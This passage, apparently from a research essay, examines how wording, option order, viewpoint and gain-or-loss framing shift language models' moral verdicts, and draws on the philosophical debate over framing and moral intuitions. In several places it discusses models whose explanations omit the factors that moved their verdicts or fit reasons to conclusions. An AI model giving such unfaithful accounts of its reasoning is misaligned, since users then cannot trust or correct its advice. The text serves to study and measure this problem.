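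If the wording was informative, the change of verdict is easier to defend, but failing to mention the wording is a more serious omission, because the model relied on an assumption about the friend's losses that belongs among its reasons. A user who knows nothing about earlier losses can correct the mistake only if the answer includes that assumption.

McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish errors, which break a rule of rational choice in an experiment, from mistakes, which lead to bad results in ordinary life. A model that draws conclusions from wording may commit errors in a study, where the researcher writes both versions, and still give better advice to real users who chose their words for a reason. Tests in which the researcher assigns the wording can't show whether it does.

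### The dispute about human moral intuitions

Philosophers have had a similar argument about people. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, challenges the idea that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. As Demaree-Cotton sets out his argument, it has four premises:

1. If people form moral intuitions under conditions that make them unreliable, and should realize this, the intuitions need confirmation from other beliefs.
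2. An intuition is unreliable wherever framing can affect it.
3. Framing can affect moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People should be aware of this.

He concludes that a moral intuition formed in such a situation is justified only if other beliefs confirm it.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but rejects the second, because an intuition can be subject to framing and still be reliable if the frame rarely changes it. Sinnott-Armstrong's examples of unreliability are a process that is wrong at least half the time and a belief with a 45 percent chance of being wrong. In the studies Demaree-Cotton reviewed, an average of about 80 percent of judgments would have stayed the same under a different frame. She is inclined to think this is reliable enough for initial, provisional justification, though she admits her intuition about the cutoff is not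 very strong.

The figures favor her even more if framing is the only source of error. When a judgment changes between two frames, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but the other may be right. If both frames are equally common, a flip rate of 20 percent guarantees an error rate of only 10 percent. Framing would have to change 90 percent of judgments to guarantee the 45 percent error rate that Sinnott-Armstrong mentions. The real error rate could be much higher, because a judgment can be stable and wrong.

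Two later replies dispute her conclusion. Andow (2016) argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can still cause trouble by changing how strong an intuition is, even if the verdict stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) object in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between separate groups can't accurately measure how many judgments depend on a frame. McDonald and colleagues raised a similar objection to her 80 percent figure. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong showed the same people different frames and concluded that the results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

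For models, the question is whether a user can rely on a single answer. The objection about separate groups mostly does not apply, because researchers can give both frames to the same model and count how often its answer changes. Many of these rates are not far from Demaree-Cotton's 20 percent. Viewpoint rewrites changed 24 percent of verdicts, and gain-loss wording changed 32 percent of recommendations. By her standard, most of these answers would count as fairly reliable.

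That conclusion is too generous, partly because averages include many easy cases, whereas people tend to ask for advice when they are unsure. On the Reddit posts where models' own answers varied most, the expected flip rate was 35 to 55 percent.

A real prompt also contains several frames at once, and their effects could add up. Demaree-Cotton raised this worry about people but found no research that could settle it. If five features of a prompt each had an independent 20 percent chance of deciding the verdict, the chance that at least one did would be 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵). Real effects aren't fully independent, but Oh and Demberg's results suggest that they add up in models. The most consistent model they tested gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only 12.6 percent of dilemmas.

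She also asks whether a 20 percent rate means that everyone is affected a fifth of the time or that a fifth of people are affected all the time. A directional shift is a further concern in models, because millions of people may consult the same model and it can push them all the same way. If they consulted different friends, some of the friends' biases would probably cancel out.

Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for confirmation is easier to meet with a model than with a person, because a user can present the case differently in a new conversation. Agreement between the answers would rule out only the effects of the frames the user tried, but disagreement would be a clear warning that the verdict may depend on the frame.

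A model's well-argued explanation is weaker confirmation of its verdict, because the model may be able to argue equally well for the opposite one. Skill in moral argument doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found these effects to be about as large in professional philosophers as in other people.

### Four tests for classifying an effect

The direction, size and exploitability of a frame effect, along with the model's stated reasons, can help decide whether the effect is better described as a hidden influence or as noise.

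An effect that pushes many verdicts the same way is a better candidate for a hidden influence than one that moves them in different directions. The direction has to be moral, such as toward blame or inaction. A bias toward the first option has a moral direction only if the order is fixed, for example if a company always lists "the man was wrong" first.

Size matters because leaving out a large influence distorts an explanation more than leaving out a small one. Matton and colleagues have a measure that captures this. They change one factor in a question, such as a candidate's age, and calculate how far the model's answers move:

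effect of a factor = average of D_KL(answers after the change ‖ original answers)

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answer probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The average covers all alternative values of the factor. Matton and colleagues then count how often explanations cite each factor, and define faithfulness as the correlation between the factors' effects and their citation rates. They applied this to facts in a question, not to its wording, but the table uses invented numbers to show how it could work for the gambling case.

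| Factor | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of savings at risk | 0.40 | 90% |
| Use of the friend's password | 0.25 | 70% |
| Whether the man told his friend afterward | 0.10 | 40% |
| Wording of the question | 0.02 or 0.30 | 0% |

If the wording has an effect of 0.02, the correlation is 0.96, so the explanations are a good guide to what matters, and leaving out the wording is a reasonable simplification. If the effect is 0.30, the correlation falls to 0.34 and the omission is serious.

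How much an effect matters in practice also depends on which part of the verdict changes. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 58 percent of the flips caused by rewriting the story changed whether the narrator was to blame. The rest only changed how the blame was shared or whether the other party was at fault.

Someone can exploit a frame effect if they control the frame and can predict which way it will shift the verdict, because they can then get the answer they want on the first try. A model whose verdict shifts unpredictably from case to case is still unreliable, but a user would have to try several wordings to get that answer.

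Researchers can also compare the reasons given under each frame. If the model lists the friend's autonomy and his savings both times but decides differently, the frame probably changed the verdict in a close case. If it discusses only autonomy under one frame and only the savings under the other, the frame has influenced which considerations the reader sees. In the loan decisions that Arcuschin and colleagues studied, a model treated the same debt ratio as decisive for one applicant and acceptable for another. Of these three patterns, the last is the strongest sign that the model fits its reasons to its verdict, although a model near a tie could also produce it by chance.

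The next table applies the four tests to the main kinds of frame.

| Frame | Direction | Size | Who could exploit it | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | Toward a position, which varies by model | Very large in some older models, small in clear cases | Whoever lists the options | Rarely compared |
| Yes-or-no wording | Toward a word, or toward affirming | From almost zero to very large | Whoever words the question | Verdicts in prose mostly match the ratings |
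| Action or omission | Toward inaction in most models | 6 to 55 percent of contested pairs | Whoever can present the act as already under way | May reasonably refer to what is already happening |
| Gain or loss in advice | Toward more negative advice | About a third of recommendations | Anyone who describes the odds | Not compared |
| Viewpoint | Toward shared blame or no blame | About a quarter of verdicts, with other changes mixed in | Hard for the narrator to exploit | Slightly more confident |

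Option order is closest to noise when it varies at random, but a fixed order becomes a hidden influence on every user of that form, even if the model's designers didn't intend it.

Much of the yes-no bias is best described as a measurement error. Huang's free-text verdicts closely match the ratings, which suggests that the model's judgment is often stable enough and that the one-word answer is a poor measure of it. The error still misleads a user who sees only "no".

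Omission effects need the most care because a preference for inaction can rest on moral reasons. Suppose the man asks either whether to freeze the account or whether to cancel a freeze the bank has already scheduled. A model might advise against acting in both cases because it treats interference as needing special justification, or because the bank has already reviewed the case. The explanation should give these reasons. If the model cites only autonomy when advising against the freeze and only the savings when advising against cancelling it, the preference for inaction is a hidden influence.

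Loss wording is the strongest candidate for a hidden influence. Its effect on advice is large, well above noise, and nearly always in the same direction, and anyone selling a product can exploit it by quoting the success rate rather than the failure rate. The main defense of letting wording affect advice is that a user's choice of words may be informative, but this doesn't apply when a seller chose the words.

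Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that both viewpoint rewrites moved verdicts away from blaming a single party and toward blaming everyone or no one. A narrator who switched to the third person could therefore escape blame or lose a verdict in their favor. The rewrites also changed the vocabulary and the answer labels, so the effect of viewpoint alone cannot yet be classified as a hidden influence or noise.

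### What a useful disclosure would say

Asking the model is not a good way to find out whether the wording influenced it. Models asked to look for hints sometimes report ones that aren't there, and a model can also mention a factor only to dismiss it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more often than other models. For one feature related to race, it did so in 67.5 percent of its original responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it sometimes called such details irrelevant, but that doesn't show they had no effect. Similarly, if nobody had tested it, the statement "the wording did not affect my answer" would be worse than not mentioning the wording.

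A better method is to ask the question in more than one way before replying. In the gambling case, two answers would differ 62 percent of the time if one were given under each frame, compared with 32 percent if both were given under the condemning frame. Ten answers split between the frames would reveal the frame effect more reliably, but would take about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

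The disclosure could then read: "This is a close call. I judged the freeze wrong in about half of my attempts, and the result depended heavily on the question's wording." It should also give the main considerations on each side, because the user may know which one matters more to this friendship. This is more informative than a list of every prompt feature that might have had an effect.

If the model drew a conclusion from the wording, it should state that conclusion so the user can correct it. For example, it could write, "You mentioned the chance of loss, so I assumed your friend has been losing. If you don't know that, I am less sure the freeze was justified."

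Developers can also publish patterns that no single conversation would reveal. Matton and colleagues argue that users need to know how explanations mislead, not just how faithful they are on average. Users can do little with a faithfulness score of 0.34, but if they are warned that a model becomes more negative when it reads about the chance of failure, they can include the chances of both success and failure.

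People may disagree about what to do when they learn that a different wording would change a model's answer. In one of McKenzie and colleagues' experiments, participants rated ground beef described as "85% lean" and as "15% fat", and 45 percent gave different ratings. When the researchers put the descriptions side by side and let everyone revise their answers, only 15 percent of participants did. Some users may likewise decide that a different wording deserves a different answer, but they can decide this only if they know the answer would change.

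In some cases, the most accurate reply is that the model has no settled verdict. When Huang's models answered in their own words, 1 to 2 percent of replies gave no clear verdict. Huang recommends sending such cases for further review instead of forcing an answer. The man who froze his friend's account, for example, could talk to his friend or an addiction counselor before relying on a one-word judgment.
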